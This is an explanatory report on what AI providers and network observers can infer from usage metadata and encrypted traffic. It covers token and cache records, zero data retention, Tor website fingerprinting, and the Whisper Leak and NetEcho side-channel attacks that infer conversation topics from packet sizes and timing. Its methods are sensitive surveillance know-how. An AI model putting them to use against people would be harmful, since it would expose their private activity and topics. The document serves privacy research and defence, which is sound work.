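# What usage metadata alone can reveal about what an AI model's customer is building

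## What a provider can still see when it does not read the text

Usage metadata records how a customer uses a computer service, not what the customer sends through it. A telephone company's call log, for example, lists phone numbers, times and durations but none of the conversation. Companies that sell access to AI models keep a similar log. For each request, it can include the time, the account, the model, the amount of text sent and returned, the delay, any error and the cost. The content is the text, images and files the customer sends and whatever the model returns.

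Model providers want to know what their customers build so that they can plan capacity, set prices, and look for customers who use a model to commit fraud or break into computers. Many customers, such as hospitals and banks, would rather nobody at the provider saw their text. Monitoring metadata alone would suit both sides if it revealed enough, which is an empirical question. Much of the evidence comes from related fields, especially the study of encrypted web traffic, so it matters for each result who was watching and what they could record.

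### One request and the record it leaves

A hypothetical small firm translates discharge letters for hospitals. Its software calls a provider's AI model through an API (application programming interface), an internet address to which programs send requests in a fixed format. A provider usually has separate addresses, called endpoints, for text, images, speech and so on.

The firm's server sends a letter to OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, every call carries a credential, typically a secret API key, that identifies the account, and it can also name the organisation and project that the usage counts towards. The body of the request contains the letter, the firm's standing instructions and a set of options. *Create a model response*, OpenAI's reference for its main text endpoint, lists options that include the model, the maximum length of the answer,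 the level of reasoning effort, the tools the model may call and the speed of service.

The firm can also attach a safety identifier, a fixed string for each of its users. OpenAI recommends creating it by hashing a username or email address, which scrambles the text into a string that is always the same for that user but can't be read to find the original. The provider can then count the people using an account and compare their habits without learning who they are.

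OpenAI's server cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word; models read and write in tokens, and providers bill in them. The model writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on those before it, so longer answers take longer. Once the answer has gone back to the firm, and with all the text removed, the record of the request looks something like this (the values are invented, the fields are ones OpenAI documents):

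| Field | Entry for one letter |
|---|---|
| Organisation, project, API key | three identifiers |
| Safety identifier | hash of one hospital's login |
| Created, completed | 22:14:07, 22:14:21 |
| Endpoint, model, service tier | text responses, a mid-priced model, standard |
| Status and error | completed, no error |
| Input tokens | 2,900, of which 2,000 cached |
| Output tokens | 1,000, of which 0 reasoning |
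| Web searches | 0 |
| Cost | about one cent |

The number of cached tokens helps reveal how a request is structured. The firm opens every request with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions and medical vocabulary. A provider can store the model's intermediate calculations for a repeated opening and reuse them, and OpenAI counts the reused tokens separately. Subtracting them leaves 900 tokens, which are the letter. Someone who has never seen the text can therefore tell that a fixed preamble comes before a varying document, and that the answer is about as long as the document.

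Keeping such fields apart from the text is ordinary engineering practice. OpenTelemetry, a vendor-neutral standard for software logs, includes the model name, the token counts, the reason the model stopped and the type of any error as standard entries in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Messages, system instructions and tool definitions are recorded only if the developer opts in, and the entries for messages come with a warning about sensitive information.

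Providers also add up requests. OpenAI's *Usage* reference describes totals per time interval, which an account holder can split by project, user, API key, model, service tier and whether the requests went through batch processing. Separate counters track images by size, seconds of audio for transcription, file searches and sessions of running code. OpenAI also offers a view of requests and errors by status code, down to the minute. Customers can see these figures for their own accounts, so OpenAI must hold at least as much.

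A sample record in OpenAI's *How to use the Usage API and Cost API* illustrates how much usage totals can reveal. Over about six and a half hours in January 2025, one account made 470 requests with 141,201 input tokens and 9,756 output tokens, an average of 300 tokens in and 21 out per request. Twenty-one tokens is a sentence at most, which fits labelling, pulling a name or date out of a document, or very short replies, but not writing essays. However, the same totals could come from 469 answers of one token each and a single report of 9,287 tokens. Records of individual requests would show which pattern occurred.

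An agent, which is software that uses a model and tools to work through several steps, leaves a longer record. When the model outputs a tool request, such as a database lookup, the customer's program runs the tool and sends the result back in a new request. That request can include the previous response's identifier, which links the two. The provider can then see the order of the calls and roughly estimate how long each tool took from the gap between a response and the next request. This pattern of calls, branches and waiting times is the task's call graph.

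### Streaming and encryption

Unlike the translation firm, a chat product usually can't wait for a complete answer, so the provider streams the text, sending it in small pieces as the model writes it. OpenAI does this with server-sent events, a web format in which one connection stays open and carries a series of short messages. Each message may hold one token or a few.

On the way, TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind secure web pages, encrypts each piece. OpenAI uses version 1.2 or later. The encryption hides the letters but not how many there are. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, a study of what an eavesdropper can learn from this traffic, give the relation as

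size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the plaintext is the original message, the ciphertext is the encrypted one and C is a small constant overhead. If one message holds the word "pain" and the next the word "medication", with everything around the words the same length, the encrypted messages differ by six bytes. Information that escapes in this way, through size or timing rather than through the message itself, makes up a side channel.

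Providers can use padding to obscure the sizes of streamed messages. OpenAI's streamed messages include by default a field of random characters that evens out their sizes, according to *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, part of the documentation for one of its programming libraries. Customers who trust their network can switch this field off to save bandwidth. Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts models, added a field called "p" containing a string of random length. This padding affects only what an eavesdropper sees, and the provider still has the exact token counts because it bills by them.

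### Three observers

Encryption in transit ends when a request reaches the provider, because the model needs the plain text. The provider, the operator of the machines and someone watching the network therefore see different things about the same request.

| | Model provider | Network observer | Machine operator that only rents out hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | readable during processing | no | normally no |
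| Identity | account, key, payment details | internet addresses | the account renting the machines |
| Token counts | exact | estimates from sizes | normally no |
| Size and timing of each network packet | obtainable, but absent from the usage fields above | yes | yes |
| Processor load, memory, power | yes, on its own machines | no | yes |

The network observer in McDonald and Bar Or's paper is an internet service provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, who can record but not decrypt encrypted traffic. The observer learns that the translation firm's server contacts OpenAI every evening, and roughly how much data it sends and receives. The observer can't see the individual hospitals in this traffic, because all their letters leave from the firm's server. To see a hospital, the observer would have to watch the connection between the hospital and the firm.

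A cloud company's view of its customers' activity depends on whether it only rents out computers or also runs the model service. If a customer runs its own model on rented computers, the cloud company sees load, memory and power, and would have to look inside the rented machine to find a prompt. If the cloud company runs the service itself, it is in the same position as the model provider in the table. This is the case when Anthropic's Claude models are sold through Amazon Bedrock or through the version that Google manages on its own cloud. On both, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud company is the data processor. Customers must go to Amazon or Google for the retention rules.

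Requests may also pass through an intermediary. OpenAI uses a Cloudflare service for requests to its American and European regional addresses so that decryption takes place within the chosen region. A customer who hears "encrypted in transit" may not realize that a company other than OpenAI is involved.

Because these observers have different data, one observer's success is only limited evidence that another would succeed. A network observer has no account history or exact token counts, but it has the size and arrival time of every packet. The usage record sketched above has the history and the counts, but only a start time, an end time and totals. OpenAI could presumably log when each token left its servers, but nothing in the documented usage fields suggests that it does. A result that depends on packet timing is therefore evidence of what a provider could do if it chose to record more,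 and weaker evidence about the records providers already have.

### What zero data retention forbids

Zero data retention (ZDR) limits what a provider stores, but the provider's software can still analyze the text. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and responses. Approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to retain prompts or responses after processing a request, and says its staff cannot review them. It also says its existing safety systems evaluate each interaction individually under ZDR, and previews a system that looks across several interactions. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material on arrival, and keeps suspect images for manual review whatever arrangement the customer has.

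Anthropic draws the line in much the same place. Under its older ZDR arrangement, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses once the answer has gone out. Anthropic nonetheless retains the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that check text for violations of its rules. If those systems flag a session, the company may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. (Its Fable and Mythos models need 30 days' retention and fall outside the older arrangement unless Anthropic makes an exception.)

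Zero data retention (ZDR) also does not apply to every endpoint. A customer with ZDR who uploads a file to OpenAI or submits a batch job can leave data there until someone deletes it.

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a weaker restriction than a ban on reading content. Under ZDR, software may read every prompt as long as the prompt is then deleted, and the provider may keep the software's conclusion. A stored verdict such as "probable malware, high severity" contains none of the customer's words, but it could not have been reached without reading them. OpenAI describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from customer content. Monitoring that never reads content cannot produce these verdicts. If a provider catches a criminal among its ZDR customers, that does not by itself show that usage metadata was enough, because software may have read the prompts.

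The boundary between metadata and content can be hard to see in a log, even in error codes. For example, the error object in OpenAI's responses can include a "misalignment" entry with a detailed explanation, and the example type is a potentially unintended data transfer. An automated check presumably examined what the model was doing before filling in that entry.

The data that ZDR does not cover is broadly what OpenAI calls system data, which its data-controls page defines as account data, metadata and usage data that contain no customer content. OpenAI's examples are account information, analytics, usage statistics, billing information, support requests and the schemas that customers write to fix the format of a model's output. OpenAI uses the distinction to determine where it may store data. If a customer asks for storage in Europe, OpenAI stores their content there but may store system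 data elsewhere. Similarly, for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, ZDR does not cover usage statistics if the customer has metrics logging switched on.

### Four levels of purpose

The question "What is this customer building?" has four levels. The shallowest is the form, such as a chat, a batch job or an agent. The next is the task, such as coding or translation, followed by the field, such as medicine or finance. The deepest is the intent, permitted or harmful. The translation firm shows how much the same records reveal at each level.

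Its form is easy. On weekdays between ten and midnight about 4,000 requests arrive. None of them streams, all share the same cached opening, and none waits for the answer to another. That is a batch job, even though the batch flag in the usage record reads false. (The firm has ZDR, and OpenAI's batch endpoint is not eligible for it, so the firm sends ordinary requests one after another.)

The task is harder to identify. For each letter, the length of the output follows that of the uncached input. That all but rules out summarising, which would give much shorter answers. The customer could still be translating the letters, correcting the spelling, rewriting them in simpler language or replacing the patients' names.

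The counts don't reveal the customer's field, because they can't be used to tell a discharge letter from an insurance letter or a tenancy agreement of the same length. The account name might reveal the field, but then the provider is reading a few words as well as counting.

Now suppose that the firm is a front for a gang that stole the letters and is translating them to find patients worth blackmailing. Its requests could have the same lengths, come at the same hours and go to the same model as an honest firm's. If the two firms' records are identical, no analysis can tell them apart. A classifier for intent could work only if blackmailers as a group behave differently from honest translators in some way that metadata captures, such as often opening new accounts or paying with stolen cards. One would have to measure whether they do.

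### Rare customers and false alarms

Most attempts to recover a purpose from metadata use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples and then sorts new cases. How impressive its score is depends on whether the test is closed-world or open-world. In a closed-world test, every sample belongs to one of the classes the classifier was trained on. For example, a researcher records ten applications, trains the classifier on some of the recordings and uses it to identify which of the ten produced each of the others. In an open-world test, most samples belong to none of those classes, and the classifier must be able to answer "none of these". A provider faces the open-world problem, because many of its customers will be building something that was in nobody's training set. A classifier that can only choose among ten applications will mislabel each of those customers as building one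 of the ten.

Recall is the share of true cases that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags by mistake. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Here p is the base rate, TPR is the true positive rate, or recall, and FPR is the false positive rate. The numerator is the share of all customers who are guilty and flagged, and the denominator adds the share who are innocent and flagged.

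Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 10 are harmful, and a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The classifier flags 9 of the 10 harmful customers and about 1,000 of the other 99,990, so its precision is 9 out of 1,009, or 0.9%. On a test set that is half harmful and half innocent, the same classifier has a precision of 98.9%. Accuracy is not a useful measure here either, since a classifier that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.99% of these customers.

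Catching all ten would raise precision only to 1.0%, so better recall hardly matters at this base rate. The false positive rate matters much more. For half of the flags to be right, it would have to fall to about 0.009%, or nine false alarms in the whole customer base. Showing that a classifier is that good takes a lot of data. A researcher who tests it on 1,000 innocent customers and sees no false alarms still cannot rule out a true rate of 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence, which would mean 300 false flags for the 9 true ones. McDonald and Bar Or, who were looking for conversations on one sensitive topic, projected their precision for a ratio of 10,000 background conversations to every target, almost exactly the rarity in this example.

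The penalty varies across the four levels. If 30% of customers run batch jobs, the same 90% recall and 1% false positive rate give a precision of 97%, so even a middling classifier for form is useful. Harmful intent is presumably much rarer. If 1 in 10,000 customers has it, a flagged customer has a 1 in 112 chance of being harmful. That is still far higher than the chance for a customer picked at random and may justify a closer look, but a provider that closed accounts based on the flag alone would shut out 111 innocent customers for every harmful one.

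## Website fingerprinting: recognising a page from encrypted traffic

Website fingerprinting identifies a web page from the number, size, direction and timing of the encrypted packets that carry it. Researchers have published on it since at least 2002, and it is one of the most tested ways to infer what people are doing from encrypted traffic. Its accuracy has passed 98% in the laboratory but has often been far lower on real traffic, for reasons that also affect any attempt to classify AI customers by their metadata.

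The attacker here is the network observer of the previous section. On an ordinary connection, this observer can usually see which server the user contacts, so fingerprinting adds only the particular page. Fingerprinting matters more when the user hides the destination with a virtual private network or with Tor, a free anonymity network that volunteers run. Tor Browser sends its traffic through three of the volunteers' computers, called relays. The first relay, the guard, can see the user's address but not the website, while the last, the exit, contacts the website without seeing the user's address. Tor also cuts all traffic into cells of 514 bytes, so the size of a single cell reveals nothing. The guard, and anyone between it and the user, can still see the number, direction and timing of the cells.

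### How the attack works

Suppose an observer wants to know who reads a certain guide for whistleblowers. The observer puts the guide on a list of monitored pages, has an automated browser load every page on the list many times through Tor, and records the traffic. Because the observer started each visit, they know which page each recording came from. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, monitored 103 pages and found that 70 recordings of each were enough for their best classifier to recognise 90% of new visits, with false alarms on 0.5% of other traffic. For nearly half the pages, fewer than 20 recordings were enough to recognise more than 75% of new visits.

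Software then turns each recording into a trace, a list of cells with a time and a direction for each. The direction is +1 for a cell leaving the browser and −1 for a cell arriving. A simple page might begin with one +1 for the request and twelve −1s for the text. If the text refers to a style sheet and two photographs, the browser requests them, which adds three +1s and then several hundred −1s as the files arrive. A page with no photographs and one large script produces a different sequence. Encryption hides the contents of the photographs but not the 400 cells needed to deliver them. Outside Tor, packets also vary in size, so the observer can record the size of each one too. Researchers usually cut traces off at 5,000 cells, or about 2.5 megabytes.

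The next step is to train a classifier on the labelled traces. Classifiers differ mainly in which parts of the trace they use, and this turns out to matter a lot when conditions change:

- k-fingerprinting computes up to 175 statistics that its designers chose by hand and passes them to a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer.
- Deep Fingerprinting passes the bare sequence of +1s and −1s to a convolutional neural network, a type of network that finds local patterns wherever they occur. It ignores timing.
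- Robust Fingerprinting divides the page load into short time slots and counts the cells in each direction in each slot.

Finally, the observer records a stranger's traffic and runs the classifier on it to score each monitored page. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, the observer concludes that the stranger visited that page. Otherwise, the observer concludes that the stranger visited none of the monitored pages. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed visits.

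### Laboratory results

Early work used statistics that researchers designed by hand. According to *Beyond a Single Perspective* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Liberatore and Levine compared packet-size histograms in 2006, and in 2011 Panchenko and colleagues used better statistics and a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between classes. These early methods often exceeded 80 or 90% accuracy on small closed-world sets. The Panchenko classifier reached 97.2% on website homepages sent through an encrypted tunnel, according to *I Know Why You Went to the Clinic* (Miller and colleagues, 2014).

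Deep learning then raised accuracy on Tor itself. *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam, Juarez and colleagues, 2018) reported over 98% accuracy on Tor traffic without defences. Its dataset has 1,000 visits to each of 95 websites, so random guessing would be right about 1% of the time. This was a closed-world test. The Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* describes the situation such a test imitates, in which people use Tor only for a small set of censored pages.

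The method also did well in open-world tests when they were run in the laboratory. Shadbeh and colleagues tested Deep Fingerprinting on the same 95 sites plus 40,000 visits to other pages, using automated browsers for all the visits. It had 95.1% precision and 94.0% recall, calculated at a ratio of ten unmonitored visits to every monitored one.

### Tests on real Tor traffic

Marc Juarez, one of the researchers behind Deep Fingerprinting, had warned about this in a 2014 critique. He and several colleagues changed one laboratory assumption after another and found that accuracy fell significantly. *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) links the losses to realistic numbers of sites, different browser versions, people who opened inner pages or several tabs, a different network location, and the passage of time. But Juarez and his colleagues still generated the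 visits themselves. Nobody had tested the attack on real users, because an observer who can identify the user can't see which site they visited, and so can't check whether the classifier is right.

Cherubin and colleagues solved this by measuring at the exit, where the first address lookup gives the website's domain name. Their software replaced the name with an irreversible code, predicted the code from the traffic pattern, checked the prediction, updated the classifier and deleted the trace. In one week of July 2020 it processed 3.9 million traces from 671,149 websites.

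With 5 popular sites on the monitored list, accuracy was above 95%. With 25 it was below 80%, and with 100 below 60%. Even these figures overstate the attack's success. On a second list, drawn from sites of all levels of popularity, overall accuracy was also around 60%, but the classifier missed more than three quarters of the visits to 262 of the 307 sites that appeared in the data. A single site with over 15,000 visits, which the classifier recognised almost perfectly, raised the average. Cherubin and colleagues suspect those visits were Tor Browser checking for updates.

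To protect privacy, they destroyed their models and kept no traces, so other researchers couldn't build on the data. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) therefore made a dataset that others could use, GTT23, which they describe in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*. Over 13 weeks in 2023, they recorded a random sample of traffic at eight exit relays, again with coded names. Tor sends traffic through circuits, which are paths through three relays, and Tor Browser uses each circuit for a single website. GTT23 covers 13.9 million circuits to 1.14 million domains, and 80% of those domains appear only once.

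Much of this traffic doesn't look like people reading web pages. Half of the circuits carried 25 cells or fewer, at most about 10 kilobytes, whereas over 90% of web pages are larger than 450 kilobytes. About 4% of circuits connected to ports other than the usual web ports. Jansen and colleagues compared GTT23 with 28 earlier datasets and found that almost all of them consisted of automated visits to selected pages, mostly the front pages of popular sites.

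Deng and colleagues tried eleven classifiers on GTT23, with 100 monitored sites and 20,000 test visits to sites absent from the training data. The best had a precision of 50.3% when monitored and unmonitored visits were equally common, and 36.3% when unmonitored visits were five times as common. The comparable precision in the laboratory was about 95%, with unmonitored visits ten times as common.

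### Why accuracy falls

Accuracy falls as sites are added, even when nothing else changes. In a closed-world experiment with their own automated browser, Cherubin and colleagues got 91.2% accuracy with 5 sites, 76.2% with 50 and 52.2% with 750. With more sites, it is more likely that two have nearly the same traffic pattern. The two precision figures from Deng and colleagues give a rough estimate of this effect on real traffic. If both come from the same threshold, then for every 100 correct identifications, the classifier mistook one monitored site for another about 80 times. With equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored visits, it mistook an unmonitored site for a monitored one only about 19 times per 100 correct identifications.

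Websites also change. Shadbeh and colleagues trained classifiers once and then tested them on new recordings two and six months later, from the same location:

| Time since training | Deep Fingerprinting, precision | Deep Fingerprinting, recall | Robust Fingerprinting, precision | Robust Fingerprinting, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 95.0% | 98.9% | 95.5% |
| 2 months | 91.0% | 80.5% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
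| 6 months | 83.6% | 58.0% | 85.7% | 67.3% |

As a classifier ages, its recall falls much faster than its precision. After six months, an observer can still trust most matches but misses a third or more of the visits. Retraining helps, and it can take few new visits. Deng and colleagues followed 102 sites for 16 months and gave each classifier ten new visits per site. One classifier, Robust Fingerprinting, was then 81% accurate after nine months and 70% after sixteen, though most of the others did considerably worse.

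People also open several pages at once, which mixes the cells of one page with those of another. Deng and colleagues merged the traffic of two to five tabs and measured average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds into a number between 0 and 1. ARES, a classifier designed for this problem, scored 0.78 and Deep Fingerprinting 0.46. Robust Fingerprinting, which had coped best with changing websites, scored 0.03. A guard relay can avoid most of the problem, because Tor Browser gives each site its own circuit and the guard can see the circuit numbers. When Shadbeh and colleagues ignored the circuit numbers and separated the traffic by time alone, Deep Fingerprinting's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell only from 0.939 to 0.920. But their monitored visits were orderly ones made by an automated browser, without the deliberate mixing of tabs in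 the experiment by Deng and colleagues.

The last cause, training data that differ from real use, is probably the most important. Cherubin and colleagues trained one classifier on automated visits and another on real ones, and tested both on real traffic. For the easiest set of five sites they tried, average precision was 0.03 after training on automated visits and 0.52 after training on real ones. (For other sets of five it was as low as 0.02 even with real training data, so a lot depends on which sites the observer cares about.)

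*CELLSHIFT* (Jansen, 2026) helps to separate this cause from the others, because its tests were closed-world and so excluded rare and unknown sites. When Jansen trained Deep Fingerprinting on exit traffic and tested it on guard traffic, it identified 79% of automated visits to 421 pages. On real traffic to only 100 popular sites, with the guard's view estimated from exit recordings, it identified 46%. Jansen then generated extra training traces by shifting the time of each cell to imitate different network delays, which raised the 46% to 70%. That is still far below 98%, even though each site had a thousand recordings. Real visits to a single site vary a lot. Among GTT23 domains with more than one circuit, over half had circuit lengths whose standard deviation exceeded their mean.

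*Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Song et al., 2026) compared scripted browsing with browsing by people. According to a summary by Lantern (2026), which makes software for getting round internet censorship, classifiers that were almost 99% accurate on scripted traffic fell below 10% on human traffic. Lantern also reports that training on human traffic helped less when the test user was not in the training data, with the accuracy of Deep Fingerprinting on a ten-site task falling from 78.2% to 48.7%.

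Shadbeh and colleagues disagree with the pessimists. They ran a guard relay in Canada and recorded real users' traffic as background, without trying to find out where it went. Automated browsers in Australia made the training visits, and others in Canada made the test visits. With ten background visits for each monitored visit, Deep Fingerprinting achieved 95.6% precision and 92.2% recall. They think Cherubin and colleagues handicapped the attacker, because an observer at an exit relay learns only the domain. A classifier trained there must therefore treat hundreds of different pages as one class, sometimes with as few as ten examples. Moving from exit to guard seems to matter less. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024), in *Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor*, simulated a correction for the move, but Shadbeh and colleagues point out that their median F1 score was still only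 0.35.

I̶t is a good argument about labels, but it leaves the human visitor out.

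## Whisper Leak: inferring a conversation's topic from packet sizes and timing

A chatbot that streams its answer produces a trace of packet sizes and times. This trace can follow the text much more closely than a web page's does, because one packet may carry one word. In November 2025, McDonald and Bar Or, two researchers at Microsoft, described Whisper Leak, an attack that uses these traces to pick out conversations about money laundering. They projected that, against many of the models they tried, it could find one such conversation among 10,000 others without a false alarm. A provider looking for a rare kind of customer faces similar odds, so the accuracy of this projection matters.

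### What a streamed answer leaks

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) uses the example sentence "I have an itchy rash", split into five tokens, one per word. Counting the space before each word, the tokens are 1, 5, 3, 6 and 5 characters long. If a server sends each token in its own message, with 100 bytes of fixed text around it, the messages are 101, 105, 103, 106 and 105 bytes. Encryption adds a constant to each, which an observer can subtract. Some services instead resend the whole answer so far with every new token. The messages are then 101, 106, 109, 115 and 120 bytes, and the differences between them give the same token lengths.

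Packet arrival times show how fast the model is generating text. On its own, a model takes about the same time to generate each token, but many providers speed it up with speculative decoding. The server guesses several tokens ahead, and the model checks the guesses in one step and keeps the correct ones. Predictable text therefore arrives in bursts, and unusual text arrives more slowly. The gaps between packets also depend on the model, the hardware and server load, so timing is a noisier guide to the text than packet size.

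### Reconstructing answers from token lengths

Weiss and colleagues tried to recover the words themselves. Lengths alone leave too many possibilities, and the researchers counted 795,600 grammatical completions for a sentence with one blank for a four-letter noun and another for a five-letter noun. They trained one language model to turn the lengths in an answer's first sentence into text, and a second to do the same for each later sentence, using the guess for the previous sentence as context. Training on sample answers from the assistant under attack also helped, because AI assistants tend to repeat themselves.

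They reconstructed 29% of answers accurately and inferred the topic of 55%. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, gives 27% and 53% for the same attack. In early 2024, 11 of the 16 services they examined leaked token lengths, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude. Google's Bard and GitHub's Copilot did not. They also alerted Cloudflare, which then added the padding mentioned earlier and published an article, *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*.

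An attack that infers the text of an answer from the length of each token fails when a service puts several tokens into one message. McDonald and Bar Or asked whether an observer could still recognise the topic without trying to read the answer.

### The Whisper Leak experiment

McDonald and Bar Or chose a single topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it. Many are nearly identical, such as "Is money laundering illegal?" and "Hey, is money laundering illegal?" They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. For background, they sent 11,716 unrelated Quora questions, once each, on subjects such as rainbows, coding bootcamps and job screening. They shuffled all the questions and inserted extra spaces at random to make each request unique, so that the provider could not reuse a stored result. For every answer, they recorded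 the size of each encrypted message and the time since the previous one.

They then trained three classifiers to separate the money-laundering conversations from the rest:

- LightGBM builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.
- An LSTM is a neural network that works through a sequence step by step.
- DistilBERT is a small language model. McDonald and Bar Or sorted the sizes and times into 50 bins each and gave it the bins as if they were words.

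One version of each classifier used packet sizes, one used timing and one used both. McDonald and Bar Or tested them on 20 phrasings that were not in the training data and took the median of five random splits. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is almost the same as the average precision in the website experiments. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and one that guesses scores the share of target conversations in the test, which was roughly half here.

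Whisper Leak reports that 17 of the 28 models exceeded 98%, but its results table shows 13 models at 98% or more and 17 above 97%. The selection below shows how much the models differed, using the best classifier for each.

| Model | Best score | Sizes only | Times only | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100.0% | 64.3% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 99.1% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 4.4 |
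| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 98.6% | 76.7% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 84.0% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 17.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 83.5% | 81.6% | 82.8% | 55.3 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 77.5% | 74.9% | 57.6% | 1.0 |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 71.2% | 70.5% | 67.7% | 2.2 |

Packet sizes accounted for nearly all of the attack's success against the most vulnerable models. Timing was at least as useful as size against Google's models, which send many tokens at once. McDonald and Bar Or suggest that grouping tokens may explain the low scores for Google's and Amazon's models. That fits Google's results, but Amazon's Nova Pro sent about one token per message and was still among the hardest to classify, while Qwen sent more than four and was among the easiest.

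In the test, target conversations were about as common as background ones. In real traffic they would be rare, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected precision for 10,000 background conversations for every target conversation. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision at 5, 10 and 20% recall. An observer would then miss at least four fifths of the target conversations, but every conversation they flagged would be on the target topic. For eight of those models, projected precision was still 100% at 50% recall.

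### Testing the 10,000-to-1 projection

At that ratio, the precision formula from the first section becomes

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × FPR)

where FPR is the false positive rate. Everything depends on how precisely the experiment measured this rate, and so on how many background conversations were in the test. McDonald and Bar Or do not state the number, but one can work it out from their results. For four models, the projected precision at 50% recall is 10.5%. Solving the formula gives a false positive rate of about 0.043%, or one in 2,350. A fifth of the 11,716 background questions is 2,343. Apparently the researchers held back a fifth of the background, as they did with the phrasings, and 10.5% is the result of a single false alarm. Other entries in their table fit as well: 3.8% and 2.8% are what three and four false alarms out of 2,343 would give.

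A projection of 100% therefore means that none of about 2,343 background conversations set off an alarm. As with the 1,000 innocent customers in the first section, zero errors in n trials still allow a true error rate as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Here that is 3/2,343, or 0.128%, which is 12.8 false alarms per 10,000 background conversations.

| Recall | Projected precision | Lowest precision the test allows |
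|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 100% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 100% | 1.5% |
| 50% (eight models) | 100% | 3.8% |

If an agency monitored a million background conversations and 100 about money laundering, at 20% recall it would flag 20 of the 100. The test is compatible with both no false flags (100% precision) and 1,280 false flags (1.5% precision), though the true precision may well be high.

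The five random splits do little to change this. Even if all 11,716 background questions had been tested without a false alarm, precision at 20% recall could still be as low as 7%. To guarantee even 50%, the researchers would have needed about 150,000 background conversations and no false alarms. They collected a larger set for one model, GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with 121,111 conversations, about 109,000 of them background. Scores rose as they trained on more of this set, but they published no projection from it. Testing on a fifth of its background conversations with no false alarms would guarantee a precision of only 13%.

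The choice of background questions also makes the test easier, because a classifier can tell an answer about money laundering from one about rainbows without detecting much that is specific to either topic. A harder and more realistic test would include questions such as whether tax evasion or insider trading is illegal, because those answers probably also consist of a short yes, a definition and a list of penalties. The 100 target questions were narrow too, and none resembled asking how to move cash through a restaurant, which is also about money laundering. Identifying the topic also reveals little about intent, since bank trainees ask whether money laundering is illegal.

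McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge on Microsoft's blog that the precision figures are projections, limited by the amount and variety of their data, but still call the threat practical. They expect longer conversations, or several from one user, would make the attack stronger, and that varied real traffic could make it weaker, but they tested neither prediction.

### Padding, grouping and dummy packets

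McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, which resisted them more than most models did:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting dummy packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

In a simulation, grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models, though sending 4.4 tokens per message had not protected Qwen. Dummy packets don't slow the answer, but they typically double or triple the traffic. Their effect varied a lot. When the classifier used only packet sizes, they cut its score for xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1% but did not lower it for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

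Providers have mostly chosen random padding as their defence. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying them in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Some other providers declined, and several never answered. All the main results predate the fixes.

It is hard to know how much the padding helps. McDonald and Bar Or say that it reduces the attack on Azure to a level they no longer consider a practical risk. Yet the classifier scored 92.9% with padding, higher than the 91.3% it scored on the same Azure model without padding in the main experiment. The two sets of recordings may have had different mixes of target and background, which would make the scores incomparable. The number of false alarms at low recall would be more informative, but McDonald and Bar Or don't report it for padded traffic. Padding also doesn't change the timing of the packets.

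### NetEcho and the second connection

Padding by the provider also protects only part of the route. Many people use a model through another company's website. The provider sends its padded stream to that company's server, which decrypts it, removes the padding and forwards the text to the user's browser. If the server forwards one token at a time, someone on the user's Wi-Fi can measure the length of each token.

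In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed seven common ways of deploying a model and found that only one, the model companies' own chatbots (such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), was fully protected. They then tested whether a classifier could tell which of ten topics a conversation was about, once with medical questions and once with legal ones. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

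| Service | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o through OpenAI's API | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| A separate chatbot website using GPT | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek's API | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | 98.2% | 92.9% |

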